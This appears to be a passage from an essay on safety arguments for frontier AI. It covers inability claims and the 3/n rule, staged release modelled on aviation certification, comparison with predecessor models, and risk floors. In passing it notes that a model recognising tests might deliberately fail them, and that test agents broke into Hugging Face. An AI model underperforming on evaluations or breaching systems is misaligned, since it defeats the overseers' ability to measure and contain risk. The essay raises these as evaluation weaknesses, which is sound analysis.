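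### Showing what a model cannot do

A developer can avoid estimating a probability if it shows that its model lacks an ability the catastrophe requires. The companies' capability thresholds rest on this idea. The argument works best when the model falls far short of the ability, testers have given the model every reasonable form of help, and the harm could not come about in another way.

The 3/n rule applies here as well. If a model fails at a task 30 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 10%, but criminals who can keep trying may still succeed. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 attempts without a success. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If one success is enough to cause the harm, adding users raises the risk in the same way as repeated attempts by one person.

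New tools or further training can also make the test results out of date. A model that recognises tests might fail them on purpose. This is implausible for a weak model, so an argument from inability can be quite convincing at first, but it gets weaker as models improve.

### Starting with a small release

Another reply is that nobody has to prove a product safe for its whole life before its first use. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think this explains how aviation regulators can reasonably certify aircraft software. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but test pilots might fly only about 1,000 before certification. The regulator needs enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, that record is evidence for the next six, when the fleet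 is larger.

The calculation starts from the probability g that the software has no dangerous fault at all. If a faulty version fails on each flight with probability q, the chance of n flights without a failure is

g + (1 − g) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink however many flights there are. If g is 99% and the first 1,000 flights are clean, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is about 99.75% for the worst value of q. Staged release has cut the risk for this period from a possible 1 in 100 to about 1 in 400. To reduce it to 1 in a million, the developer would have to be 99.9996% sure from the start that the software had no dangerous fault.

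*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which the size of each stage depends on a conservative forecast of safe operation. This approach suits cars and aircraft because one crash kills a limited number of people, and engineers can ground the rest of the fleet afterward. A small AI release can work the same way if the model cannot reach outside systems and any harm shows up quickly.

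Staged release stops working once a single failure could spread beyond the people in the trial. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were only taking part in a test. If the first failure kills everyone, no one is left to use what was learned. A developer also learns little from a small release about a fault that appears only when millions of copies interact, or when a rare kind of user arrives. Each large increase in users or access therefore needs a new argument.

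### No worse than the previous model

Developers might instead compare a new model with one already in use for some time. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) work out how much evidence from winter driving is worth when a self-driving car moves to summer conditions. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

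The aim is to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer situations. After 200 failure-free summer trials, the worst-case confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter trials raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer trials would. Further winter trials help less and less, because they can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

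In this example, only the car's surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. A new frontier model is a harder case because developers usually release it to offer more capability than the old one. The comparison is most convincing when the new model is a restricted version of the old one, or when the developer has only added a safeguard. It no longer holds when the new model gains a dangerous ability, or when people start using it for things they never tried with its predecessor.

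Even a perfect comparison between a new model and an old one shows only that the new model's risk is no higher. If the old model was in use for two years without a catastrophe, that provides two of the three million catastrophe-free years needed to show that its risk is below the line.

### The same uncertainty without a floor

Defenders of a floor can fairly reply that the continuous duty also needs a risk estimate. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity seems infinite if a system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and they look to ALARP to make the problem manageable.

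A floor makes a difference when nobody can establish how large the risk is. The £100 million monitoring system that halves the risk of extinction is worth buying if that risk is above about 1 in 82 million a year. British law puts the burden of proof on the developer, which could hardly prove that its risk was so low. But with a floor at 1 in a million, an optimistic risk model might be enough to excuse the developer from buying the system. For precautions that cost almost nothing, the developer would not need a precise estimate.
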